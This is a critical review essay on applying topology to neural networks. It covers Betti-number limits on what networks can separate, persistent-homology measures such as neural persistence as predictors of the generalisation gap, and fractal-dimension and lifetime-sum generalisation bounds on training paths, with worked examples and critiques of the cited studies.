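Rabiza uses Olah's examples to illustrate topological explanation and concludes from them that, in general, n-dimensional data sets need n + 1 units in the hidden layer. This is false as stated, because a network needs no hidden units when a hyperplane separates the two classes, whatever the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, if one class lies to the left of a line and the other to the right, a single threshold separates them.

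Even n + 1 units are not always enough. Suppose six intervals along a line alternate between classes A and B. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units computes a function with at most three straight pieces, so it can cross a threshold at most three times, but these data require five crossings.

Rabiza claims that the model would classify the one-dimensional data accurately if it had two or more hidden units. This claim also needs two corrections. The units have to be in the same layer, because a network with two layers of one unit each still fails. And having enough units only makes a solution possible, so training still has to find it.

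Whether a network can separate two classes depends on how they lie relative to each other, which Betti numbers don't record. A disc inside a ring and a disc beside a ring have the same Betti numbers, because in both cases each shape is one piece and the ring has one loop. Under Johnson's conditions, a network needs a layer of three units to separate the first pair, but it needs no hidden layer for the second. Olah makes a similar point with two linked rings in three dimensions, which can be separated only by using a fourth dimension.

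The explanation of the failure has to cite both the enclosure and the width, because sliding the disc out of the ring would remove the obstacle, and so would adding a third unit. The enclosure and the width are fixed before training, so they clearly explain the failure rather than the reverse. This explanation fits Lange's idea of explanation by constraint well.

### How many pieces can a network cut out?

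Besides showing whether a network can enclose a region, the same approach can compare networks by how complicated a region they can cut out. Bianchini and Scarselli did this in 2014 for networks with sigmoid-type activations. According to *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), they were the first to measure the complexity of decision regions by Betti numbers. They found an exponential gap between deep networks and networks with one hidden layer in the sum of the Betti numbers, but their results don't give separate counts of pieces and holes.

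Such a gap can come from folding. Two ReLU units can compute 2|x| − 1, which folds the interval from −1 to 1 in half and stretches it to its original length. Ten layers of this use 20 units and give an output that is positive on 513 separate intervals. A single hidden layer of 20 ReLU units produces at most 21 straight pieces, so its output can be positive on at most 11 intervals.

Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, studied this question by training ReLU networks of one to six layers, each from 100 random initialisations. Their two-dimensional data sets had 5,000 points and were built from discs and rings, with up to 30 pieces and 30 holes. Below a certain width, which depended on the data, the networks never reached zero error. With one hidden layer, for example, 12 units were enough to learn two discs but not two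 discs and two rings, which a network with 26 units could learn. Training also took longer on more complicated data.

From these results they conjectured that the largest number of pieces grows at least as fast as h^ℓ, where h is the width of the first layer and ℓ the number of layers. They then inferred a minimum width for data with a given number of pieces. This doesn't follow, because a lower limit on the number of pieces a network can produce shows only that a certain width is enough. Showing that a width is necessary would take an upper limit. The experiments don't settle the question either, since 100 failed runs may mean that no suitable weights exist or only that training didn't find them. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* has since proved that deep ReLU networks have an exponential advantage in the number of pieces, as Guss and Salakhutdinov had conjectured.

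### What trained networks do to the shape of their data

These theorems are about what some choice of weights could do, whereas Naitzat and colleagues studied trained networks. They made three artificial data sets whose Betti numbers they knew in advance. The first had nine discs in the nine holes of a larger disc. The second had nine pairs of interlocking solid rings. The third had nine groups of nested shapes, each with a sphere of one class between a larger sphere and a ball, both of the other class. For each architecture they collected about 30 or more networks that classified every training point correctly and got only about 0.01% of new points wrong.

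The Betti numbers fell as the data passed through the layers, in most cases until each class was one piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU. The loops of the interlocking rings lasted longest, and in shallower networks most of the change happened in the last few layers.

Naitzat and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. In one test, they reduced each image of a handwritten digit to 50 numbers, and networks with ten layers of ten units then learned to tell zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the zeros, at the smallest of three scales.

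| Activation | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 10 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 525 | 408 | 266 | 156 | 9 |

The sum for the input depends heavily on the choice of scale. At the middle scale, it is 6 rather than 525. At the largest, it is 1, which means the zeros start as a single piece without holes and there is nothing to simplify.

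The results for leaky ReLU don't fit well with Naitzat and colleagues' account, in which ReLU glues points together and the hyperbolic tangent does so only through rounding. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.2, so it is one-to-one, like the hyperbolic tangent, and can't glue points together. It also lacks the flattening at large inputs that makes rounding matter for the hyperbolic tangent. Yet it simplified the zeros much faster than the hyperbolic tangent did.

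Weight matrices that flatten the data could partly explain the reported change in topology. The way Naitzat and colleagues measured distance could also have made some changes in geometry look like changes in topology. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and counted the steps between points. A layer that only stretches and squeezes the data can change which points are neighbours, so the measured Betti numbers may fall even though the underlying topology is the same.

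The training method also makes the final collapse less surprising. Naitzat and colleagues trained the networks on artificial data until nearly all outputs were close to 0 or 1, so each class had to end up as a tight cluster. A network that had memorised random labels with the same confidence would have to do the same. The study included only networks that did well on new data, so it can't show whether this simplification is related to generalisation.

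### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

Expressive limits can make some errors on new data unavoidable. Johnson's theorem doesn't prevent a network with two units per layer from perfectly fitting a finite sample from the disc and the ring, because the boundary can leave a corridor between the training points. But the network must then misclassify some unseen points. Guss and Salakhutdinov state more generally that if no network of a given design can produce a decision region with the same Betti numbers as the true class, then every such network misclassifies some points.

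Their theorem assumes that the two classes together fill the whole input space. It fails without that assumption. For example, a straight line between the disc and the ring beside it classifies every point correctly, even though the region on the ring's side has no hole.

Even where such a theorem holds, the error may be tiny, because the corridor through the ring can be very thin. Olah noted that a corridor this thin might hardly affect accuracy, though he suspected that networks forced into such solutions would train badly. The one-dimensional example has no room for a corridor, so the error there can't fall below a quarter.

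It is also unclear how often real data contain such obstacles. A fully connected network with 512 units per layer meets Johnson's condition on width if its inputs are colour images with 3,072 values. The width matters only if one class encloses another in all 3,072 dimensions. Olah thought it unlikely that images of cats surround images of dogs, although he found more complicated kinds of linking plausible. Commenting in 2025 on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on his post, he wrote that topology had been useful in places but that after a decade he had not made much progress with it.

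These results show why some networks cannot fit their data. They do not address the main puzzle about generalisation, because the networks Zhang and colleagues trained fitted their training data even when the labels were random. Adding units removes topological obstacles, but it also makes random labels easier to memorise.

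## Do networks with simpler or clearer internal topology generalise better?

Several groups have applied persistent homology to a trained network's weights or activations and compared the result with its accuracy on new data. They define a simple or clear topology differently. Some look for a single long-lasting loop, while others use a score that ignores loops and records only how pieces merge.

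### Neural persistence

In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) proposed a score that uses only the weights. The points are the neurons in two neighbouring layers. Each connection has a strength between 0 and 1 instead of a distance, calculated by dividing the absolute value of its weight by the largest absolute weight in the network. All the neurons start as separate pieces. As a threshold falls from 1 to 0, each connection is added when the threshold reaches its strength. When a connection of strength w merges two pieces, it ends a bar of length 1 − w. The last remaining piece has a bar of length 1.

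The layer's neural persistence is the square root of the sum of the squared bar lengths. To make layers of different sizes comparable, Rieck and colleagues divide it by √(n − 1), where n is the number of neurons in the two layers. They then average the results over the layers.

The same weights can give a layer different scores, depending on which neurons they connect. Suppose a layer connects two inputs to three outputs through four connections of strength 1 and two of strength 0.2. If one input has strong connections to all three outputs and the other has a strong connection to one of them, all five neurons join at strength 1. Only the last piece has a bar of nonzero length, so the score is 1/√4, or 0.5. If both inputs instead have their strong connections to the same two outputs, the third output stays separate until the threshold reaches 0.2. Its bar has length 0.8, and the score is √(1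 + 0.64)/2, about 0.64.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, networks had higher neural persistence if they were trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, or with batch normalisation, which rescales activations. These networks also had higher test accuracy.

Rieck and colleagues also used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. The usual rule stops when the loss on held-back validation data no longer improves. Theirs stops when neural persistence no longer rises, so it needs no held-back data. They compared the two rules on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, under 625 combinations of settings. On average, their rule stopped about half an epoch sooner (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and gave accuracy 0.08 percentage points lower. When most of the training and validation labels were random, the usual rule stopped late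 or never, while theirs remained stable. On CIFAR-10, however, their rule sometimes trained for up to 15 epochs longer than the usual one. In a small convolutional network that could reach 91.7% accuracy, it lowered accuracy by up to 4 points.

A stopping rule based on neural persistence can work if the score levels off at about the right time, even if networks with higher scores don't generalise better. An experiment in Rieck and colleagues' appendix suggests that they don't. They set the initial weights of some small networks so that neural persistence was about 0.90 before training, rather than the usual 0.38. After training, these networks and the usual ones reached similar accuracies. Among the networks that started at about 0.90 and finished between 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy ranged from 9.8%, which is about chance, to 86.3%. This was close to an intervention on neural persistence, and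 it had no clear effect on accuracy.

### How much of the score is topology?

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, investigated what neural persistence measures. They trained 1,440 fully connected networks with two to four layers of weights on three sets of small images, and 60 linear classifiers on the same sets. They then randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the values of the weights, and so their variance, but destroys any pattern in which neurons have the strong connections.

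Shuffling changed neural persistence considerably in the linear classifiers. Their weights connect directly to pixels, and the large weights concentrate on the informative ones. In the deeper networks, shuffling usually changed the first layer's score, but statistical tests showed no difference in any later layer. Most changes in those later layers were below 0.02, about as much as the score varies between training runs.

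This is a serious problem for neural persistence as an explanation of generalisation. Shuffling a trained layer's weights would normally ruin the network's answers. If the score stays the same after shuffling, the score can't distinguish a working network from a scrambled one.

Without any such pattern, neural persistence mostly reflects the variance of the weights. When most strengths are close to zero, their variance is low and pieces merge late, so neural persistence is high. Among linear classifiers trained on the same data, the logarithm of the variance accounted for about 99% of the differences in neural persistence. The relation was also roughly linear in the larger deep networks.

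Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. Stopping when the variance levelled off took two more epochs on average and gave slightly higher test accuracy. It was also about as good at distinguishing networks trained with and without dropout or batch normalisation. Rieck and colleagues had tried a simple alternative, the overall size of the weights, but it never triggered a stop. They took this as a sign that neural persistence detects something otherwise hidden among the weights. Girrbach and colleagues' results suggest that variance would have been a better simple statistic to try.

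Girrbach and colleagues then designed a replacement measure based on routes from the network's inputs to its outputs, where each route is only as strong as its weakest connection. The new measure did not depend on variance, but it was no better as a stopping rule. They concluded that assessing generalisation from the weights alone remains difficult.

Neural persistence also fails the rescaling test for ReLU networks. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and constant term by a thousand, and dividing its outgoing weights by a thousand, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But that neuron's incoming weights are then by far the largest in the network, so almost every other connection has a strength close to zero, and neural persistence in every other layer rises to nearly its maximum.

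### Predicting the gap from activations

A measure based on activations avoids some of these problems, because activations depend on the data as well as the weights. *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues, 2020) uses neurons as the points or, in a convolutional network, the average outputs of filters. Two neurons are close if their activations rise and fall together across the training images, even if no connection joins them. A loop is a ring of neurons in which each is more strongly correlated with its neighbours than with the neurons on the other side.

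Corneanu and colleagues read off two numbers. If a loop appears at distance b and disappears at distance d, then

life λ = average of (d − b)

midlife μ = average of (b + d)/2

The predicted generalisation gap is c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃, where the coefficients are fitted to other networks with known gaps. Subtracting the predicted gap from the training accuracy gives an estimate of the test accuracy.

Networks with a longer average life tended to have smaller gaps (average correlation −0.76), while those with a higher midlife tended to have larger gaps (average correlation 0.82). So in networks with small gaps, loops formed at shorter distances and lasted longer. The paper is inconsistent, which makes this result easy to get backwards. Its formula requires positive coefficients, so the predicted gap would grow with life. It also defines distance as the correlation itself but describes highly correlated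 neurons as the ones that connect, which would need a distance that shrinks as correlation grows.

The average error in predicted test performance was 8.45% for recognising objects, 5.52% for recognising facial movements and 4.60% for assigning every pixel of an image to a category. This is much less accurate than using a labelled test set, although Corneanu and colleagues call the two equally accurate. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, a test on 10,000 images has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. When they left out a whole data set while fitting the coefficients, the errors for object recognition ranged from 4.79% to 22.46%. The method needs no test data for the network being assessed, but fitting the coefficients requires test data for other networks.

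The correlations may also arise just because life and midlife reflect how much training data a network had. To get a wider range of gaps, Corneanu and colleagues trained each network on 30%, 50% or 100% of the available data. Less data usually means a larger gap, and it may also change which neurons are correlated. The results tables don't include a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average gap, so it is hard to tell how much the topology adds.

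### The 2020 prediction competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, asked researchers for measures that accurately predict how well a network generalises, and gave them a common collection of trained networks on which to compare these measures. They hoped a good measure would also improve understanding or lead to better bounds. None of the three winning measures came from a theoretical bound.

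Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, later tested a topological measure on two of the competition's eight tasks. One task has 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the other has 54 trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each point is a neuron, represented by its activations on 2,000 training images, and the distance between two neurons is 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation. Large networks have too many neurons for the full calculation, so Ballester and colleagues drew 20 samples of 3,000 neurons from each network. The best predictors were the averages and standard deviations of the distances at which features appear and disappear, sometimes together with the squares of these numbers.

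They fitted a linear regression to half the networks in a task and used it to predict the gaps of the other half. The table compares the results with those of the three winners. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Measure | R², CIFAR-10 | R², SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths of pieces and loops (Ballester and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.93 |
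| Robustness to altered images (team Always Generalize) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Consistency of internal representations (team Interpex) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Graph built from internal representations (team BrAIn) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The topological measure came second on both tasks, so it has some predictive power. But the generalisation gap also depended strongly on network depth, and when Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the topological numbers, the networks clustered by depth. Some of the measure's predictive success may therefore come from detecting depth, which is already known from the architecture.

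Ballester and colleagues also found that, among networks of the same depth, those whose features disappeared at larger and more uniform distances had smaller gaps, which depth can't explain. But they saw this pattern in a plot and didn't report how well it predicts the gap at a fixed depth. The pattern also may not agree with Corneanu and colleagues' result, because a loop that disappears at a larger distance has both a longer life and a higher midlife, unless it also appears at a different distance. Midlife would fall only if the distance at which loops appear dropped by more than the distance at which they disappear rose.

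Ballester and colleagues suggest that pieces merge late when neurons are only weakly correlated, which means the network has learned many different features. This gives it more expressive power, which should help it generalise. The link between expressive power and generalisation is doubtful, since networks that memorise random labels are also very expressive.

It is also unclear whether the prediction needs topology. The distances at which pieces merge come directly from the correlations between neurons, so the average correlation might predict the gap just as well. Ballester and colleagues compared their measure with those of the competition winners, but not with the average correlation. That comparison seems worth making, given what Girrbach and colleagues found about variance. Summaries that emphasise the longest bars, which people usually treat as the real features, did worse than averages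 over all the bars. This suggests that the general spread of correlations matters more than any particular hole.

Ballester and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that would push deaths to larger distances and reduce their spread. This would let researchers change the property instead of only observing it, but they would still have to show that the term didn't improve generalisation in some other way, for example by making neurons less correlated without affecting the loops.

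### A circle of edge detectors

The closest thing to such an experiment concerns the filters of convolutional networks, which slide over an image and respond to local patterns. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so it can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, collected the 6,400 first-layer filters of 100 networks trained on MNIST. They shifted and scaled each filter's weights to a common mean and size, then kept the 30% of filters in the densest regions.

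The barcode of these points had one long bar for a connected piece and one for a loop. The filters around the loop detect edges, places where an image changes from light to dark. The edge rotates gradually through a full circle as you move around the loop.

Networks can classify images reasonably well without this circle in their first layer. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found no significant circle there in networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, although these networks classified about 77% of test images correctly. A circle appeared in the second layer, and in the first layer of networks trained on colour images. In VGG16, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the circle was the dominant structure in every layer from the second to the twelfth.

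For their main experiment, they trained three versions of a small network on MNIST and tested them on SVHN. This is harder than the usual test of generalisation, because the new images come from a different source. In one version, they fixed the first-layer filters as 64 evenly spaced points on an ideal circle of edges. In another, they fixed the filters at random values, and in the third, they trained them as usual. All three reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. The table gives their SVHN accuracy, averaged over three runs.

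| First-layer filters | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Fixed to an ideal circle of edges | 28% |
| Fixed at random | 12% |
| Free to change in training | 11% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so only the circle helped noticeably, and even that network was usually wrong. Still, this is better evidence than a correlation, because Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson chose the filters before training, so neither better generalisation nor longer training could have produced the circle.

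They also trained a network on SVHN and tested it on MNIST, where it got 54% right. The longest-lasting loop in its first-layer filters had a lifetime of 1.27, compared with 1.10 after training on MNIST. They take this as evidence that a clearer circle goes with better generalisation. But SVHN contains more varied digits, including some that look handwritten, and this could explain both the better accuracy and the clearer circle.

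The fixed-filter experiment has a different problem, because replacing random filters with filters from the circle changes more than the topology. It also makes each filter an edge detector. The filter's weights sum to zero, so its output doesn't depend on the overall brightness of a patch, whereas a random filter's output generally does. House numbers vary widely in colour and background, but their outlines look more like those of handwritten digits. Edge detectors might therefore help a network trained on one data set generalise to the other, even if the circular topology were irrelevant.

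One control would keep the filters in a circle but stop them from detecting edges. Each filter is a point in nine dimensions, so a researcher could apply the same random rotation to all 64, choosing one that keeps the sum of each filter's weights at zero. The rotation would leave the barcode unchanged. If accuracy on SVHN stayed near 28%, the circular arrangement would explain it. If accuracy fell to about 12%, edge detection would be the better explanation.

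A second control would keep the edges but break the circle, by leaving out a third of it and spreading the 64 filters along the rest. A gap that wide would prevent a loop from appearing at any scale. The remaining arc would still contain edges at every angle, although some would have the light on only one side. If this network did as well as the one with the full circle, the loop would be unnecessary.

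Another of Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's experiments comes closer to comparing topologies. They added the responses of fixed filters to a network's input. The filters came from either the circle of edges or a larger family that also includes line detectors and has the topology of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. Both families did better than random filters, and the circle did best. With the circle, networks learned 3.5 times as fast on SVHN and twice as fast on MNIST. But the two families contain different filters, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of topology from the effect of what the filters detect either.

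### Transformers and the order of events

Researchers have recently applied persistent homology to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows activations across training checkpoints. It represents each prompt as a point, given by the activation at the prompt's last token, and uses straight-line distances between points, with 250 prompts per condition. The behaviours it measures are how often the model refuses requests and how long its answers are, so it doesn't show whether a clearer topology goes with a smaller generalisation gap.

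*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) is more relevant. Grokking is when a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later, often suddenly. One task in the study is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. The numbers form a circle, so a network that has learned the rule might well represent them in a loop.

In a fully connected network with p = 149, the loops became more prominent in the first layer, which turns each number into a list of values. In the third layer, the total length of the loop bars fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10, while the longest bar grew. One loop became clearer as the others shrank, as one would expect if good generalisation came with a simpler topology.

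However, generalisation consistently improved before the corresponding changes in topology, so those changes are unlikely to have caused the improvements. Both could result from the network gradually learning a general method for addition, with the loop becoming visible only once the method is well established. The timing doesn't rule out a causal role, though, because a loop could start to help before it is clear enough for persistent homology to detect. Testing this would require disrupting the loop early in training and checking whether generalisation still improves.

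## Does the shape of the training path limit the generalisation gap?

Classical bounds have to hold for every possible weight setting. The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey limit only the largest generalisation gap on the training path, usually on the stretch after the training loss has levelled off. Nearly all of them have the same form:

largest gap ≲ √( (size of the path + dependence on the data + log(1/ζ)) / n )

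Here n is the number of training examples, ζ is the probability that the bound fails, and ≲ means the inequality holds up to constants. The first term depends on the shape of the path. The second arises because the path depends on the training examples, and it has been harder to handle than the first.

### From covering a path to its dimension

Suppose someone had chosen the path before seeing any data, and that N balls of radius δ in weight space cover it. If the loss changes by at most L times the distance moved (an L-Lipschitz loss), all the networks in a small ball have nearly the same loss, so checking the centres is enough. At a single centre, the probability that the training loss falls far below the true loss shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples, n. The probability that this happens at any of the N centres is at most N times as large. The largest gap is therefore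 at most roughly √(log N / n).

Covering a shape takes more balls when the balls are smaller. A line segment needs about 1/δ balls of size δ, and a filled square needs about 1/δ². The exponent is the box dimension, which can be a fraction such as 1.26 for a very jagged curve. Substituting this count into the formula gives a gap of about √(dimension × log(1/δ) / n). The number of weights matters only as an upper limit on the dimension, so a network with a million weights could have a small gap if its training path had a low dimension.

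Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to stochastic gradient descent in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They modelled training as a Feller process, a continuous-time random motion that can jump suddenly and whose future depends only on its present position. According to Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, the jumps reflected the observation that gradient noise is occasionally very large. Şimşekli and colleagues' proof also needed the path to satisfy a strict regularity condition at every scale, which let them use the Hausdorff dimension, a close relative of the box dimension.

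Real training takes separate steps, which Şimşekli and colleagues joined with straight lines. A path made of finitely many straight lines has dimension 1 however much it zigzags, so any difference in dimension between two runs comes from the idealised random process, not from the steps the computer took.

### Why counting pieces gives a spanning tree

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, removed the random process and the regularity condition. They used a dimension based on persistent homology in degree zero, which records how pieces merge but not loops.

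As the threshold t grows, the points on the path merge into fewer pieces. If we ignore connections between points already in the same piece, the remaining connections join all the points without closing a loop, so they form a tree. Adding connections from shortest to longest in this way is a standard method for finding the minimum spanning tree, the tree with the smallest total length. A merger at distance t ends a bar of length t, so the finite bars have the same lengths as the edges of the tree. The α-weighted lifetime sum, E_α, is the sum of these lengths, each raised to the power α.

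The persistent homology dimension is the value of α above which E_α stays bounded as points are added. For n + 1 points spaced evenly along a segment of length 1, the tree has n edges of length 1/n, so E_α = n^(1−α). This grows without limit if α is below 1 and never exceeds 1 otherwise, so the dimension is 1. For n points on a grid in a unit square, the tree has about n edges of length about 1/√n, so E_α is about n^(1−α/2) and the dimension is 2. Birdal and colleagues estimated the dimension of a training path by computing E_α for random samples of increasing size from the path and plotting it against sample size on logarithmic axes. If the slope is m, the estimated dimension is α/(1 − m), which gives 1 for the segment and 2 for the square.

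For any bounded set, the persistent homology dimension equals the box dimension, so despite its name it is a geometric property rather than a topological one. For example, a continuous deformation turns a straight segment into the Koch curve, one side of the fractal snowflake. Both are one piece without holes, but the segment has dimension 1 and the curve about 1.26. The dimension is invariant only under transformations that stretch or shrink distances by limited factors.

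The resulting bound holds when n is large enough:

largest gap ≤ 2B √( (dimension + 1) log²(nL²)/n + log(7M/γ)/n )

B is the largest possible loss, γ is the probability of failure, and M is a constant that limits how strongly the path can depend on the training data. With B = L = 1, n = 50,000 and a dimension of 2, the bound would be about 0.17 even without the term containing M.

Birdal and colleagues also added the dimension to the training loss as a penalty. In a proof of concept, this raised test accuracy and reduced the gap, especially for learning rates and batch sizes that would otherwise have given poor accuracy. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute it. This is a kind of intervention, but the penalty also changes how the weights move, much as a different learning rate would, so we can't credit the improvement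 to the dimension alone.

### A distance between losses, and why finite paths have dimension zero

In 2023, as Tan and colleagues explain, Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli replaced the straight-line distance between two weight settings w and w′ with the average difference between their losses on the training examples:

ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ |ℓ(w, zᵢ) − ℓ(w′, zᵢ)|

With this distance, the proof no longer requires the loss to be Lipschitz, which is hard to check for a deep network. The distance also passes the rescaling test, because two weight settings that compute the same function have the same losses and are therefore at distance zero.

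Neither version of the dimension fits a real training run, however. A run of 5,000 steps visits only a few thousand points. Once the balls are so small that each contains a single point, shrinking them further doesn't increase N, while log(1/δ) keeps growing. The dimension of any finite set of points is therefore zero. The slope method still gives a positive number because it describes how the points spread out at the scales the sample can resolve. That number may be useful, but it isn't the dimension in the theorems.

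### A bound for finite runs

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoided this problem by putting the lifetime sum itself into the bound. For any α between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

largest gap ≤ 2B√(2 log(1 + K·E_α)/n) + 2B/√n + 3B√((I + log(1/ζ))/(2n))

where K = 2(2L√n/B)^α and I is the total mutual information between the path and the training data.

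A path of four weight settings at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on a line has a minimum spanning tree with edges of length 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so with α = 1 the lifetime sum is 1. If B = L = 1 and n = 50,000, then K is about 894. The first term is 0.033 and the second is 0.009, for a total of 0.042. This would guarantee a gap of at most about 4 percentage points, which would be excellent.

The shape of the path has little effect on the first term, because the lifetime sum appears inside a logarithm. A sum of 10 would raise the term only to 0.038, and a sum of 1,000 to 0.047. A standard result, Massart's lemma, gives a simpler replacement for this term, 2B√(2 log T/n), which holds for any T networks, however they are arranged. For 5,000 networks this is 0.037. In this example, measuring the tree gives a smaller value than counting the steps only if the lifetime sum is below about 5.6.

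The third term could be far larger than the other two. It depends on I, the total mutual information between the training path and the data. I is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probability of an event involving both and the probability it would have if the two were unrelated. The term is about 0.09 if I is 100, but more than 2 if I is 50,000, which makes the bound useless because the gap can't exceed 1. If the path revealed as much information as one coin flip about each of 50,000 training examples, I would be about 34,700 and the term about 1.8. Nobody has measured I for a real training path, and Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for doing so.

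The bound can depend almost entirely on the information term when a network memorises its training data. Suppose a network has fitted 50,000 random labels in ten classes, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did, and continues to fit all of them as training goes on. One of the distances that Andreeva and colleagues use counts the training examples that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. By that measure, all the networks on this path are at distance zero from each other, so the lifetime sum is zero and the first term vanishes. But the gap is about 0.9, so by the theorem the information term must be at least 0.89, which requires I to be about 8,800 or more. A network that had fitted the true labels perfectly would also have a lifetime sum of zero, so with this distance the shape of the path can't distinguish learning from memorising once the training error stays at zero.

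Andreeva and colleagues proved a second bound, based on magnitude, which is roughly the effective number of points in a set at a chosen scale s. Two points at distance d have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 2 if they are far apart. For larger sets, the calculation assigns a weight to every point, and positive magnitude is the sum of the positive weights. The first two terms of the bound become

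(2/s) log(positive magnitude) + sB²/n

and the information term remains. For the four-point path with s = √n, all the points count as separate, the magnitude is 4 and these terms add up to 0.017. With s = 0.01, the magnitude is only 1.005 and the terms add up to about 1, which rules out nothing. Yet Andreeva and colleagues found that positive magnitude at s = 0.01 still correlated quite well with the gap in some experiments. In those cases the bound may not be what produces the correlation.

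### Stability in place of information

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced the information term with something that researchers can estimate. Suppose one replaces J of the training examples and trains again. The method has stability parameter β if each network on the old path has a counterpart on the new one whose loss on any input differs by at most βJ, averaged over the randomness of training. When β is small, the path hardly depends on any particular group of J examples. The proof can then swap in J fresh examples at a cost of 2Jβ and treat the path as if it had been chosen before seeing them. A larger J makes the estimate of the loss more precise but increases the cost, and a compromise between the two leads to

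average largest gap ≤ β^(1/3) × (2 + 2B + 2B × average of √(2 log(1 + K·E_α)))

If β were 1/n, the bound for the four-point path would be 0.31. This is about seven times the 0.042 above, but that figure leaves out an unknown term. Whether β is that small depends on the training method. For smooth, convex losses, Tuci and colleagues derive a worst-case value of order T²/n for T steps. With 500 steps and 50,000 examples, T²/n is 5.

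They therefore estimated β by experiment, replacing 50 training examples, retraining and comparing losses on 500 held-out inputs. This tends to underestimate β, since testing more inputs could only raise the estimate. They did this for a vision transformer, which classifies images, and for GraphSAGE, a network for graph data. Across eight settings, the estimated bounds ranged from 48 to 105 percentage points, while the largest gaps they observed ranged from 4.6 to 12.8 points. They calculated these bounds using Massart's lemma to avoid estimating L, so the bounds depend on the number of steps and on β but not on the path's shape.

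An upper bound explains a small gap only if the whole bound is small. If a valid bound were 5 points, a gap of 40 would be impossible, and the proof would show why. This would be an explanation by constraint, like the minimum amount of wax needed for a honeycomb. A bound of 105 points explains nothing, because no gap can be that large. A bound of 48 points, if valid, would rule out the 90-point gap of a network that has memorised random labels. But it wouldn't explain why the gap is 5 points and not 40, or why one network has a smaller gap than another, since both gaps could be far below their bounds.

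This newer bound depends heavily on stability, which multiplies everything else in it. Stability means that a few examples don't strongly affect training, and it isn't a property of the path's shape. The bound also holds only on average over data sets and training runs, and only for the straight-line distance, so it doesn't cover the loss-based distances that often did better in experiments.

### Do the measures track the gap?

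Even if the bounds are too large to be informative, their shape terms might still correlate with the generalisation gap. Andreeva and colleagues tested this on vision transformers and graph networks. They started from weights that already fitted the training data well and trained each network for another 5,000 steps at each combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes.

Kendall's coefficient is the share of all pairs of runs in which the run with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which the order is reversed. The granulated version compares only runs that differ in one setting. It computes one coefficient for the learning rate and another for the batch size, then averages them. The table shows these averages for measures that use the distance between losses.

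| Measure | ViT, CIFAR-10 | Swin, CIFAR-100 | GraphSAGE, digits as graphs | GatedGCN, digits as graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology dimension | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| Lifetime sum | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Positive magnitude, s = √n | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The lifetime sum and positive magnitude clearly did better than the dimension. For the first transformer, ViT, the dimension's low average combines a coefficient of 0.93 when the learning rate varied with one of −0.67 when the batch size varied. The choice of distance also mattered. The lifetime sum's average for ViT was only 0.32 with straight-line distances, perhaps partly because Andreeva and colleagues had to compress the weights to fit the calculation into memory.

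Andreeva and colleagues took the highest test error along the path and subtracted the training error at the end, which is not quite the largest generalisation gap. If a network's training and test errors both rise temporarily, its true gap may not change, but this measure goes up. Such a path is also likely to have a longer tree. This is less of a concern because they report that their main conclusions still hold when they use the gap at the end of training.

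The learning rate is a more serious problem. If every step on a path doubled in length but kept its direction, the straight-line lifetime sum with α = 1 would double. The granulated coefficient doesn't remove the learning rate's influence. When only the learning rate varies, the coefficient will be high if the lifetime sum and the gap both rise steadily with it, even if neither affects the other.

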